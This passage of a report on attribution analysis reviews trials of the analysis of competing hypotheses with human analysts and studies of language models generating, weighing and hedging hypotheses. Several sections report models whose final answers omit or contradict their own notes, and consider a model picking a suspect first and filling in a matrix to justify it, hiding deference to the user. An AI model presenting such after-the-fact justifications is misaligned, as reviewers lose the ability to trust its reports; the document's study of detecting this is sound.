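The early studies were small. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) aimed to use a case closer to real analysis than the usual laboratory puzzle. The published version of the experiment had 24 participants. ACH reduced confirmation bias among participants without analyst experience but not among experienced analysts, who showed less of it to begin with. It did not make either group more willing to abandon their first hypothesis.

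*Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared ACH with a method that breaks Bayes' rule into steps. Neither improved accuracy, and ACH made people's probabilities less coherent, meaning that they broke the rules of probability more often, for example by adding up to more than 100%. People who use a worksheet based on Bayes' rule will not necessarily reach the right answer, even though the rule itself is correct.

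Neither method helped people handle clues that repeat one another. ACH users tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. The ministry's analyst made the same mistake with the technician's note.

The result was the same in a task with less tidy evidence. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 Canadian graduates six cases of graffiti and asked whether each suspect was a gang member or a street artist. This resembles the last step of an attribution, when the analyst has a suspect and asks whom the suspect works for. The evidence included a background check, in which one answer was rated "likely" or "highly likely", and claims from two informants, graded for reliability and credibility much as TrendAI grades technical evidence.

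Participants first said what probability they attached to each term and grade, so the researchers could calculate the probabilities implied by each person's own readings. On average, these implied probabilities were 33 points away from 50%, while the stated ones, after the researchers scaled them to add up to 100%, were only 13 points away. People in both groups therefore moved much less than their own reading of the evidence warranted, and ACH did not help.

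The six cases also formed three mirror-image pairs, with the evidence for "gang member" and "street artist" swapped, so a consistent judge would swap the two probabilities as well. ACH users' answers differed from an exact swap by an average of 22 points and the other participants' by 18, a small difference that fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). ACH users also gave weight to claims they considered no better than a coin toss, which moved their ratings about a third as far as claims they considered certain.

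Two trials by other researchers measured bias instead. Karvetski and Mandel report that Whitesmith (2019) gave people an intelligence scenario and found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which they read the evidence. According to notes that a reader posted on Hypothes.is (2024) about a review of the trials, only seven of the 46 participants were intelligence analysts. A trial that small could easily miss a modest benefit.

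Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave 191 law students a criminal case with a main suspect (*Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*). Some students learned about ACH, and the others received general information about biases. Both groups preferred questions that might clear the suspect, and they did not differ in how likely they thought the suspect was to be guilty. The students may have had little confirmation bias to begin with, which would have left ACH little to correct.

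Naming alternative hypotheses may not be enough to reduce bias. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* describes earlier experiments in which people played expert witnesses hired by the defence or the prosecution. Giving them alternative scenarios did not make their assessments of a witness less partisan.

Mandel co-wrote both papers on the British analysts and both Canadian studies, so most of the evidence on accuracy comes from one group of collaborators. An independent trial with experienced analysts would be more useful than another sample of graduates.

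### Teams, audit trails and long cases

Supporters of ACH can reply that the trials tested it on the wrong kind of work. A real case may involve more evidence than anyone can keep in mind, several analysts working together, and reviewers who later need to check how the analysts reached their conclusion. Heuer recommended ACH particularly for controversial issues on which analysts want to leave an audit trail.

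The British trial provides the best evidence on the last point. Dhami and colleagues found that only 16 of the 25 ACH users reached a final conclusion that matched their own revised matrix. In the other group, all 16 analysts whose notes allowed the comparison reached conclusions consistent with those notes. Anyone who audited the matrices of the other nine ACH users would have found reasoning that had not led to the analyst's conclusion, so a matrix is useful as an audit trail only if the analyst followed it.

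Supporters can object that these analysts did not really use ACH. Only five of the 25 followed the rule in step 5 and counted inconsistent evidence alone, while most also counted the evidence in favour. This is a fair objection to the trial as a test of the written procedure. But the organisation's own trainers had taught the analysts, so it is a reasonable test of what happens when an agency adopts ACH. A British defence handbook departs from the rule as well, telling analysts to score how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis and add up all the scores. In the graffiti study, the software walked participants through the standard scoring, and they still did no better. (They had only a one-page introduction, so lack of practice may have played a part.)

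The argument that ACH might help with long cases is harder to dismiss. Twelve clues fit on one page, but a matrix might be most useful for organizing hundreds. Mandel and colleagues see no reason why ACH should help with murky evidence if it doesn't help with tidy evidence, but this objection is only partly convincing because long cases also have more evidence to organize. The closest test is the complex case that Cheikes and colleagues used. Experienced analysts gained nothing from ACH in that case, but the sample was too small to settle the question.

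Nobody has properly tested ACH with teams either. Dhami and colleagues describe a study of nine three-person groups of students in which confirmation bias persisted, most strongly in groups whose members began with similar beliefs. All nine groups used ACH, so the study cannot show whether they would have done worse without it. A shared matrix could at least show colleagues which piece of evidence they disagree about. The American agencies' two-day review of the evidence on the origin of COVID-19 worked in much the same way, though the agencies remained divided afterwards.

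For attribution, the most promising part of ACH may be step 6, in which analysts consider what would follow if a critical item of evidence were misleading. Fifteen of the British analysts who used ACH made this kind of check, compared with one of those who did not use it. An analyst who had made it for the forged record in Olympic Destroyer would have had a reason to examine the record more closely. But the trial could not show whether the check helps, because the instructions said that the captured man had taken a truth serum. A trial with planted evidence would be a much better test for attribution.

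Intelligence trainers sometimes say that ACH can do no harm and is better than nothing. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) rejects both this view and the assumption that analysts without a technique rely on flawed intuition. The trials support at least the second objection. Most of the untrained British analysts organised the evidence, and 16 of the 25 drew a matrix, without being told to. An agency could reasonably keep the list of alternatives, the comparison of clues and the check for misleading evidence, but drop the score.

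### How well calibrated are working analysts?

Intelligence analysts can be well calibrated when they forecast events in their own field. Mandel and Barnes compared strategic forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts with what later happened. The review quoted on Hypothes.is describes the analysts as well calibrated but significantly underconfident, meaning that the events they considered likely happened more often than their probabilities implied.

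The Canadian record consists of forecasts rather than attributions. A forecast usually comes true or fails by a certain date, but who carried out a cyberattack may never become known. The record also cannot be compared directly with the figures for language models, because the hard-easy effect makes a comparison fair only if analysts and models answer the same questions.

Analysts appear much less skilled in the tribes task. This may be because forecasting in a familiar field draws on knowledge and experience, while the tribes task required them to combine twelve percentages by hand. Attribution requires both skills, because an analyst has to know the groups and then combine the evidence about each one.

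Brief training in probability seems to help with the second skill. Karvetski and Mandel describe an earlier experiment in which Mandel asked analysts for the probabilities of two alternatives and then asked them to choose one. The share who always chose the alternative they had called more likely rose from 53% before training to 83% after a short lesson in drawing tree diagrams for Bayesian problems. This measures consistency, not accuracy, and some of the gain may have come from practice.

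### Correcting judgments afterwards

An agency can also adjust its analysts' probabilities afterwards, without changing how they reason. If they are regularly underconfident, it can make their forecasts more extreme, most simply by squaring the odds. A forecast of 70% has odds of 7 to 3, and squaring them gives 49 to 9, or 84%. A forecast of 50% doesn't change. Mandel and Barnes found that making the Canadian analysts' forecasts more extreme removed much of their underconfidence.

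An agency has to know which way its analysts err before it adjusts their judgments, because a correction for underconfidence would make overconfident analysts worse. To find out, it needs a long series of judgments with known outcomes. Courts or defectors have settled only a handful of attribution cases, so few agencies could learn the right correction from them, and borrowing one from forecasting would be risky.

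Adjusting probabilities so that they add up to 100% doesn't require knowing the outcomes. Suppose an analyst at the ministry gives A 70%, B 50% and all others 30%, a total of 150%. Dividing each figure by 1.5 gives 47%, 33% and 20%. Mandel and colleagues made a similar correction to the answers about the four tribes, which reduced the average gap from 0.23 to 0.15 and removed nearly all of the difference between the ACH users and the others.

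They then averaged the corrected probabilities of all 50 analysts, which reduced the gap to 0.09, 61% below its starting value. Most of the benefit came from the first few analysts, and adding a fourth brought no significant gain. Karvetski and colleagues also found large gains from correcting and averaging, in the same experiment where ACH and the Bayesian worksheet had failed.

The 61% drop in error overstates how much the analysts knew as a group. When Mandel and colleagues averaged random numbers in the same way, the error shrank by a similar amount. Random answers drift towards 25% for every tribe as more of them are averaged, and answering 25% for every tribe gives a gap of about 0.14. Only the further fall to 0.09 reflects what the analysts knew. Averaging their answers also brought the four tribes closer to the correct order, which it never did for the random numbers, so the analysts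 did know something.

American intelligence agencies have tried something similar on real questions, in a classified prediction market where analysts forecast events. According to Mandel and colleagues, Stastny and Lehner (2018) found that the market's forecasts were substantially more accurate than those from conventional analysis. The gain cannot be credited to averaging alone, because participants could also see the combined estimate and revise their own.

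Averaging analysts' judgments reduces only the errors they do not share. If three analysts at the ministry misjudge the leaked tool in different ways, their mistakes will partly cancel, but if all three relied on the same mistaken report blaming group A, the average will still contain that report's error.

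## Do models weigh other explanations, and does structure help them?

Language models can usually list several plausible explanations for a set of facts, but they often fail to use the evidence that would distinguish them. Procedures that make models compare explanations seem to help a little. None of the studies behind these findings involved identifying who carried out an attack. In most, models had to find a hidden fault in a machine, a computer system or a simulated organism. Like attribution, these tasks have one true cause among several suspects, but they don't involve an adversary who might plant false evidence.

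Suppose group B broke into a foreign ministry's network and a model attributes the intrusion to group A. The model may never have considered B. It may have considered B but not checked for evidence that would distinguish the two groups, such as the use of a server that only B rents. Or it may have found B's server in the logs and still attributed the intrusion to A. A longer list of suspects helps only in the first case.

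### Thinking of other suspects

*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can propose good hypotheses without being told the answer. Its benchmark, HypoArena, contains 988 cases made from finished documents, including research papers, company filings, reports on IT failures and official accident investigations. GPT-5.4 removed the conclusions from each document and kept the facts. Fifteen models then proposed hypotheses, and another model, Seed 2.0 Pro, compared the anonymous answers in pairs and chose the better of each. The comparisons also included a set of hypotheses drawn from the original document, called the reference.

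Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ranked above the reference. Each won about 71% of its comparisons, against 58% for the reference.

This is weak evidence that they think of better explanations than expert investigators do. GPT-5.4 also wrote the reference hypotheses, and for accident reports it was told to avoid the official probable cause and look for a different angle. The judge rewarded hypotheses that were specific and well supported, without checking whether they were true. The reference's rank also depended on the judge and the scoring method. A second judging model put six models above it, while Seed 2.0 Pro itself put the reference first when it scored each answer from 1 to 5 instead of comparing pairs. Human experts ranked the models in much the same order as the judge, but their published rankings leave out the reference.

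HypoArena is also weaker evidence about how models weigh alternatives than its size suggests. In the 625 research cases, a model had to settle on a single hypothesis. Models had to give several only in the 363 cases on company finances, IT failures and accidents. Of these, accident investigation is probably the closest to attribution, and only Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked above the reference there. None of HypoArena's cases came from intelligence work.

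### A menu of techniques

Zhong and colleagues then offered the models twelve structured analytic techniques adapted from an intelligence handbook. These included ACH, devil's advocacy and the premortem, in which an analyst assumes the favoured hypothesis is wrong and works out why. Each model chose which techniques to use, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of ACH.

The table shows how much each model's rating changed when it had the techniques. For scale, the best and worst models were about 340 points apart without the techniques.

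| Model | All cases | Finance, IT and accident cases | Research cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | +88 | +144 | +33 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +26 | +42 | +10 |
| GLM-5.1 | +19 | +72 | −34 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +9 | +29 | −12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +7 | +11 | +4 |
| GLM-5 | +7 | +22 | −7 |
| GPT-5.4 | +6 | +24 | −11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +6 | +24 | −12 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | +3 | +36 | −31 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 0 | +18 | −18 |
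| MiniMax M2.5 | −5 | +29 | −40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −28 | −21 | −35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −39 | −10 | −69 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −44 | −34 | −54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −58 | −15 | −101 |

Zhong and colleagues call the effects mixed and model-dependent, and the average change over all cases is almost exactly zero. But 11 of the 15 models were rated better with the techniques in cases where they could submit several hypotheses, and 12 were rated worse in cases where they could submit only one. Perhaps a technique for generating more hypotheses is little use to a model that must then discard most of them. Zhong and colleagues also found that some models developed several good ideas in their working notes but left most of them out of the final answer, a pattern they call candidate compression.

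It is unclear whether structure helps where alternatives matter, because the result depended on how the judge was asked to assess the answers. When Seed 2.0 Pro scored the same answers from 1 to 5, most models did slightly worse with the techniques, even on the finance, IT and accident cases. Neither method checked whether the real cause was on the list.

### Seeing the evidence and missing the cause

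In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) could check models' answers because they built the cases themselves. They simulated organisms with 20 genes and invented names, so that no model could look up the answer. Each organism had one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. An agent, meaning a model that takes a series of actions on its own, could run up to 31 experiments in which it raised, lowered or blocked genes and watched three visible traits. It then had to name the fault and then propose a treatment.

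Seven models made 420 attempts on 60 organisms, and all seven were better at treating the organisms than at diagnosing them. Claude Opus 4.6 cured all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but scored only 55% on diagnosis. A treatment can work by compensating for a fault somewhere else, so success does not prove that the agent understood the cause.

Gogleva and colleagues knew how each organism was wired, so they could calculate the result of any experiment under any fault. In 53 of the 60 organisms, the available experiments were enough to identify the true fault. The agents chose experiments that separated the true fault from a rival only slightly more often than random selection would. Of the 6,596 experiments they ran on organisms with a rival explanation that could be ruled out, 24.1% did so, compared with 19.2% expected at random.

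The agents usually came across such evidence anyway. In 91% of the attempts on these organisms, the agent ran at least one experiment that separated the true fault from a rival, and typically ran another 16 experiments afterwards. Yet it named the right fault in only 30% of those attempts. One agent suspected a gene called G008 and tested it in three ways. All three results favoured the true fault over G008, but 14 experiments later the agent blamed G008. (A single result did not always settle the matter. Organisms with rivals had 2.3 of them on average, and ruling out one could leave another.)

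To find out which step of the reasoning failed, Gogleva and colleagues gave all seven models one record of experiments for each of 43 organisms and asked them to choose between the true fault and a rival. The models chose correctly 88 to 100% of the time when the record also stated what each fault would have produced in every experiment, but only 51 to 74% of the time when it didn't (chance was 50%). They could find the result that distinguished the two faults in a long record and draw the right conclusion from it, but they struggled to work out what each fault would produce.

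Attribution depends on the same step, as in the case of the ministry's leaked tool. ACH requires this judgment in every cell of its matrix, so a model that judges badly will produce a neat but unreliable matrix. If an agency has records of each group's habits, it would do better to put those figures in the case file than to let the model guess.

The models were also poor at recognising when evidence could not distinguish between explanations. When two faults predicted almost the same result, the models correctly answered "undetermined" only 30 to 53% of the time. Otherwise they usually chose the fault whose prediction was numerically closer, even though the difference was smaller than the measurement noise. An analyst who did the same would name a suspect based on the ministry's phishing email, even though it fits every attacker equally well.

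Agents that both raised and lowered the activity of the faulty component were right 71% of the time, compared with 4% for those that changed it in only one direction. Testing in both directions may have helped, or agents that already suspected the right component may have tested it more thoroughly. An analyst studying a past break-in can rarely run either kind of experiment. The seven models tested did not include the strongest of late 2026, which may do better.

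### The same errors in computer failures

Studies of failures in large computer systems found similar problems. *Towards In-Depth Root Cause Localization for Microservices with Multi-Agent Recursion-of-Thought* (2026) examined 100 cases in which a model had blamed the wrong component. In 57, the model stopped before it reached the true cause. In 35, it listed the true cause but ranked another higher. In the remaining eight, its reasoning contained explicit evidence for the true cause, but its answer left that cause out.

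In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), Riddell, Riddell and colleagues ran 48,000 simulated diagnoses with six open-weight models and had GPT-5 label the errors in their written reasoning. A correct diagnosis was at least 45% less likely when the model had anchored on an early idea or failed to revise a belief. This is a correlation, and hard cases might cause both the bad reasoning and the wrong answers.

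The experiment also shows that structure can make a weak model perform worse. Llama 3.2 had the faulty component among its top three answers 31% of the time when it answered in one pass, about the same as guessing. When it had to write a plan and follow it step by step, the figure fell to 5%, largely because it often failed to finish. Larger models' results changed much less. Riddell and colleagues required three hypotheses from every model, and noticed that the second or third was often far-fetched. An instruction to consider alternatives can therefore lead a model to list explanations that have little support.

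### ChatGPT's matrix and the evidence trees

In an early test of ACH on a language model, *What ChatGPT Can and Can't Do for Intelligence* (Coulthart, Keller and Young, 2023) gave the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT the steps of the technique and some background, and asked whether Russia would use nuclear weapons in its war with Ukraine. The model proposed three hypotheses: Russia would use nuclear weapons, fight only a conventional war, or use the weapons only as a bargaining tool. It filled in a matrix and chose the third hypothesis.

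Coulthart and colleagues compared the result to an entry-level analyst's first draft. They did not score it, and the task was a forecast, not an attribution. The hypotheses also did not meet the rule that only one can be true, because a country can fight a conventional war and bargain with its nuclear weapons at the same time.

*LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues, 2024) used a later design that came closer to an analyst's daily work. It included three dossiers from intelligence training, with 41 to 111 reports each, many of them irrelevant to the plot. The system reduced each report to a short note, searched for related notes, and used a memory called a dynamic evidence tree to join them into a hypothesis that could grow as new reports arrived.

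The trees helped the models sort the reports. On one dossier, about a ship called the *Holland Queen*, the system had an F1 score of 0.81 for separating relevant from irrelevant reports, compared with 0.65 for a simple method that groups similar texts. But the models' accounts of the plots remained superficial. In the same dossier, they described the people around the ship but never guessed that it might carry a dangerous cargo.

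An evidence tree collects support for a story but does not make the model compare it with a rival. The system treats the largest chain of linked events as its main hypothesis, so it favours the story with the most material, which is the habit ACH was meant to break. Yousuf and colleagues used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models of that time. Their early tests of o1, a newer reasoning model, looked substantially better, so the poor results may not apply to current models.

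*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) returns to the matrix but keeps an analyst in charge. The model finds relevant passages and marks each one for or against each claim. The analyst can overrule these marks, and the model's proposed changes to the argument take effect only if the analyst accepts them. In a demonstration, an analyst compared the claims that the United States can and cannot close its shortage of rare-earth magnets within five years. The matrix showed that much of the evidence described problems both sides accepted, so neither claim had good support.

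Another demonstration shows why users should not simply add up the marks. Sixteen items supported a claim that a redesigned cancer drug helps patients and four opposed it, but 12 of the 16 came from mouse studies. Vink and colleagues asked four professionals for feedback, none of them an intelligence analyst, and did not measure whether the tool makes users' conclusions more accurate.

### Making a model look for trouble

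Marozzo and Liò (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Investigator*, did measure whether a forced comparison improves the answer. Their system diagnoses faulty equipment by questioning its owner, and it splits the work between three roles:

- An interviewer asks questions and forms a diagnosis.
- An investigator keeps a list of possible causes and adjusts a weight for each one after every informative answer.
- A challenger looks for an observation that would count against the leading cause, and asks about it.

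The interviewer never sees the investigator's list or weights, so the two can reach different diagnoses. When they do, the challenger asks a question that should help distinguish between them. Suppose the interviewer attributes a pump's failure to its pressure switch, and the investigator attributes it to the capacitor that starts the motor. The challenger can ask whether the motor hums when it fails to start. A hum means the motor is getting power, which counts against the switch. The system keeps the interviewer's diagnosis unless the investigator can cite something in the conversation that favours another cause and a separate check confirms it.

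Marozzo and Liò tested the system on 100 solved problems from technical forums, with a model playing the owner. A grading model scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched the reported solution. It also scored every other cause the system had considered, which shows how many points each method lost by not choosing the highest-scoring one.

| Method | Causes considered | Score of the best one | Score of the one chosen |
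|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 4.3 | 81.2 | 67.3 |
| Ask up to five questions | 4.5 | 83.3 | 72.3 |
| Alternate reasoning and questions (ReAct) | 12.7 | 86.5 | 69.0 |
| Explore many lines of reasoning (Tree of Thoughts) | 21.0 | 84.0 | 61.5 |
| LLM-as-an-Investigator | 9.0 | 89.2 | 79.2 |

The model using Tree of Thoughts considered the most causes but made the worst choices. It did worse than a model that answered immediately because considering more causes gave it more chances to choose a wrong one.

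The investigator system scored 6.4 points more than its closest rival, a model that reasoned and asked questions without the three roles (72.8). The 95% confidence intervals of the two scores overlap, but the lead was about as large when Marozzo and Liò replaced the investigating Gemini model with one from OpenAI or Anthropic. Some of the lead may come from the investigator system asking more questions, 5.2 on average against 3.7. The same Gemini model also played the owner and graded the answers, which is a reason to have humans grade them before relying on the scores.

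Removing only the challenges to the leading cause lowered the score by 5.2 points, while removing only the updates to the numerical weights lowered it by 0.7. This suggests that the challenges helped more, though differences this small could partly be chance. The result fits the human trials of ACH, in which comparing the clues seemed more useful than adding up a score.

In a smaller test with ten cases, the owner also suggested a plausible but wrong cause. The average score fell from 80 to 76, and the system adopted the wrong suggestion in two cases. Every method had to name one cause, even if the conversation was inconclusive.

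### Several analysts in separate rooms

*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that diagnoses software failures in Volvo's driverless mining trucks. The system removes the reporter's theory from the incident description and gives it to a single model analyst, which looks for evidence for and against it. The other analysts receive only the symptoms, so the theory can't influence them, and they work in separate sessions, each with a different method. A final stage merges and ranks the analysts' hypotheses, giving extra credit to those that several analysts reached.

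Every hypothesis must also come with counter-evidence or a statement that the analyst found none. Seegers and colleagues did not test a version without this requirement, so its effect is unknown. An analyst can also comply without looking very hard, by reporting that there was no counter-evidence to be found.

The system included the faulty file in its top three hypotheses for ten of 12 past incidents, compared with eight for a single agent using the same model and tools. It located the fault more precisely than the single agent in four incidents and less precisely in two, so chance could explain the gap. It also cost about 8.5 times as much per incident, and the experiment did not test a single agent with the same budget, which might have done as well.

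In one incident, the person who reported the failure blamed the truck's speed control. The single agent followed this theory in all three of its hypotheses and missed the fault, while an analyst in the new system that had never seen the theory found the fault. But in another incident, the only analyst to produce a fully correct explanation was the one that had been given the reporter's theory. An agency that hid a human analyst's suspicion from every model would miss the correct explanation in cases like the second.

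Giving a hypothesis credit because several analysts agreed on it is harder to defend, since all the analysts were copies of Claude Sonnet 5 working from the same summary of the evidence and could easily share a mistake. In the speed-control incident, the correct hypothesis ranked third because only one analyst had found it.

It is also uncertain how often the explanations were right, because the two human experts disagreed. One accepted a top-three hypothesis in nine incidents and the other in only four. The system ranked a correct hypothesis first more often than a random order would have by the first expert's judgments, but not by the second's.

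The analysts could not read or answer one another's arguments, so the experiment does not test debate. Debate would let analysts correct one another's mistakes, but it would also let a persuasive wrong theory spread, which the separate sessions are meant to prevent.

### Did the conclusion come first?

A model could choose a suspect first, say group A, and then fill in the matrix to match. The result would look careful because every cell would have a rating and group A would have the fewest marks against it.

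None of these experiments tested for this directly. Marozzo and Liò, summarising earlier research, note that reasoning can reduce bias in a model's final decisions but can also produce justifications that hide the model's deference to the user. There is better evidence that a model's answer can fail to reflect its notes. The agent that blamed G008 had recorded three results against that attribution, and some models in HypoArena left their own good ideas out of their answers. Some of the British analysts who used ACH did this too.

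In those cases, a reviewer could have spotted the problem by comparing the notes with the answer. A matrix written to fit the conclusion is harder to catch because it contains no inconsistencies.

A tester could look for such matrices by giving the model the ministry's case file twice, once with a note that the duty officer suspects group A. The note might reasonably make A somewhat more likely, but it should not change whether a phishing email is consistent with group B. If ratings like that one shift in A's favour, the suspicion has shaped the matrix.

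The tester could also have the model rate each row in a separate session, without telling it which suspect is ahead or what the other rows contain. If the matrix assembled from these ratings points to B while the model's original matrix pointed to A, the original ratings probably depended on more than the evidence in each row. This check works only for clues that can be judged alone. Kaspersky exposed the forged record in Olympic Destroyer by comparing it with the rest of the file, which a model that saw one row at a time could not have done.

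## Do a model's words of likelihood mean what readers think?

A language model's words of likelihood mean roughly what readers think, but not closely enough to rely on. Current models rank words such as "unlikely" and "very likely" in the same order as people do, but they tend to attach higher probabilities to them than people do, and the hedges they choose are a poor guide to their confidence. A model's wording can therefore mislead readers even when its assessment of the evidence is sound. The experiments on models' wording used single words, everyday sentences or exam-style questions, and none involved attribution.

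### A "serious possibility"

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies judged that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board behind the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said he had about 65% in mind, which startled the chairman because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. The other board members had agreed to the same wording, but when Kent asked them what odds they had in mind, their figures ranged from 20 to 80% (Kent, 1964, *Words of Estimative Probability*).

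Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, first tried to match 11 phrases to 11 probabilities. They gave up because the evidence in a typical estimate was too inexact for such fine distinctions, and settled on five levels:

| Kent's term | Probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 93% | about 6 points either way |
| probable | 75% | about 12 |
| chances about even | 50% | about 10 |
| probably not | 30% | about 10 |
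| almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 |

Even Kent was not quite consistent. He listed "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not", which he set at 30%, but told readers that "unlikely" meant about one chance in four. He wanted to reserve "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and to ban phrases such as "serious possibility".

Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that he was giving language a bogus precision. His scale never became binding in his time, although the bands in ICD 203 follow the same idea. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* describes another CIA survey of the period, which found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions.

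### Readers and printed scales

Publishing a scale does not ensure that readers follow it. Much of the evidence concerns the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which defines words such as "likely" numerically, as intelligence agencies do. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues tested 25 groups of people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Most readers took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the figures beside the words helped, but still only 40% of people gave percentages matching the official definitions, according to Verma, Howgego and Padma's report on the study for the news site SciDev.Net.

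A table at the back of a report helps less, because few people look at it. In an online survey by Budescu and colleagues, participants opened the linked table only one time in eight. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reanalysed another experiment and supported its conclusion that intelligence agencies' current methods fail to give writers and readers a shared meaning for words of likelihood.

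Budescu suggested that some readers' own opinion of an event affects how they interpret the word. Similarly, the review *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) says that people take the same word to mean a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe. If this also happens in attribution, a reader could count a country's record twice. The foreign ministry's analyst has already used the neighbour's past break-ins to arrive at "likely", and a minister who remembers them may then read the word as 85%.

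One remedy is to set the boundaries of each term according to how people already understand it. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) did this in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, and it improved communication among intelligence analysts compared with their organisation's existing guidelines.

### Seventeen phrases and five models

*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared five models with 123 people who had assigned probabilities to 17 words and phrases in an earlier survey. The models received each phrase in short sentences, such as "They will probably launch before us", and gave the probability that the event would happen. One of the 15 main sentences, about whether a site was a military airfield, resembled an example from Kent's essay.

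GPT-3.5's answers differed significantly from people's for 11 of the 17 phrases, and GPT-4's for 12. GPT-4's median answer differed from the survey's by 15 points for "likely" and by 10 points for "probable", "unlikely", "little chance" and "we doubt". The medians were identical for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". The gaps matter for intelligence work because "likely", "probable" and "unlikely" are on the ICD 203 scale.

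Some of the difference may come from the study's design. The people rated phrases, while the models rated events, so when a model was told that a museum was "unlikely" to be crowded at weekends, its rating may have reflected information about museums as well as the word itself. Earlier research found that such background information affects models' interpretations considerably more than people's. A model that summarises another agency's report might therefore interpret "unlikely" differently depending on which country is accused.

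Tang and colleagues also wrote ten sentences about a person's habits, once with "he" and once with "she". The pronoun made almost no difference. With either pronoun, the models' answers were further from the survey than their answers to the neutral sentences, and for some phrases the GPT models gave the same figure every time. The gap between gendered and neutral sentences is weak evidence of a gender effect, because the neutral sentences were about other subjects, such as film festivals and restaurants.

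Language had a larger effect. GPT-4's median answers in English and Chinese were 10 points apart for "highly likely" and 40 for "we doubt". For GPT-3.5, the gap on "we doubt" was 65 points. Translation may explain much of the gap on "we doubt", since a common Chinese verb for doubting, *huaiyi*, can also mean to suspect that something is true. Baidu's ERNIE-4, trained mainly on Chinese text, also differed from the English-language survey by 40 points on "we doubt". No Chinese readers took the survey, so the models may have understood the Chinese sentences correctly. An agency that uses translated reports still needs to check such verbs, because "we doubt that the neighbour did it" and "we suspect that the neighbour did it" are opposite judgments.

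Drafting an assessment requires the reverse skill, choosing a word for a probability. GPT-4 was given 20 measurements and asked to choose the phrase that best described the chance that the next one would fall within a certain range. Its choices were more consistent than random ones, but it tended to keep the same phrase when the probability rose.

### What newer models mean by "possible"

Newer models interpret these words more as people do. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) gave 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, 11 expressions without surrounding text and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and agreed with people almost exactly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

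The models assigned higher probabilities than people did to most of the other words. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among the models and 37% among people. People disagreed about this word, some placing it near zero and others near 50%, so Kent had good reason not to assign it odds. With the other words, the danger is that readers will infer too low a probability. If a model uses "unlikely" for a 25% chance and the minister takes it to mean 15%, the minister will be too ready to dismiss that suspect.

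Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model was consistent in matching words to numbers. They gave it a number and asked for a matching word, then gave it that word in a separate query and asked for a number. A model that always answered 50 would miss the original number by 25 points on average.

| Model | Average error after the round trip |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 |
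| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 |

An error of five or six points is tolerable on a scale where "likely" covers 25 points. Four of the smaller models, including GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3 8B, did worse than if they had answered 50% every time, so an agency that runs a small model on a closed network should test it this way before letting it draft anything. Asking for reasons made most models more consistent but occasionally led one to a badly wrong answer. In one run, gpt-oss-20b gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it had judged how likely the wording of the prompt was.

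### Do the hedges track the model's own uncertainty?

A model may define "very likely" as 90% but still use the phrase when its confidence is barely above 50%. To check, researchers usually ask a model the same question many times and treat the share of answers that don't contradict the first one as its internal confidence. Another model then rates how decisive the first answer sounds. The usual measure of how well the two match is 1 for a perfect match and 0.5 when the wording is unrelated to internal confidence. Leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, according to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026).

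That measure is based on how a human reader would interpret hedges. A model might instead use them consistently in its own way, such as always writing "perhaps" when its confidence is 80%, and an agency could learn to translate them. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for this consistency in 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They calculated the average internal confidence behind each phrase on one set of questions and checked whether it held for other questions. For GPT-5, the mean error in these averages was 11 points on new questions of the same kind and 26 points on other kinds.

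Gemini 3.1 Pro was steadier, with errors of 8 and 12 points, but largely because its internal confidence hardly differed from phrase to phrase. The spread across phrases was only 8% of the average. If the average was 80%, a typical phrase would be about six points away from it, which leaves little room to distinguish "likely" from "very likely".

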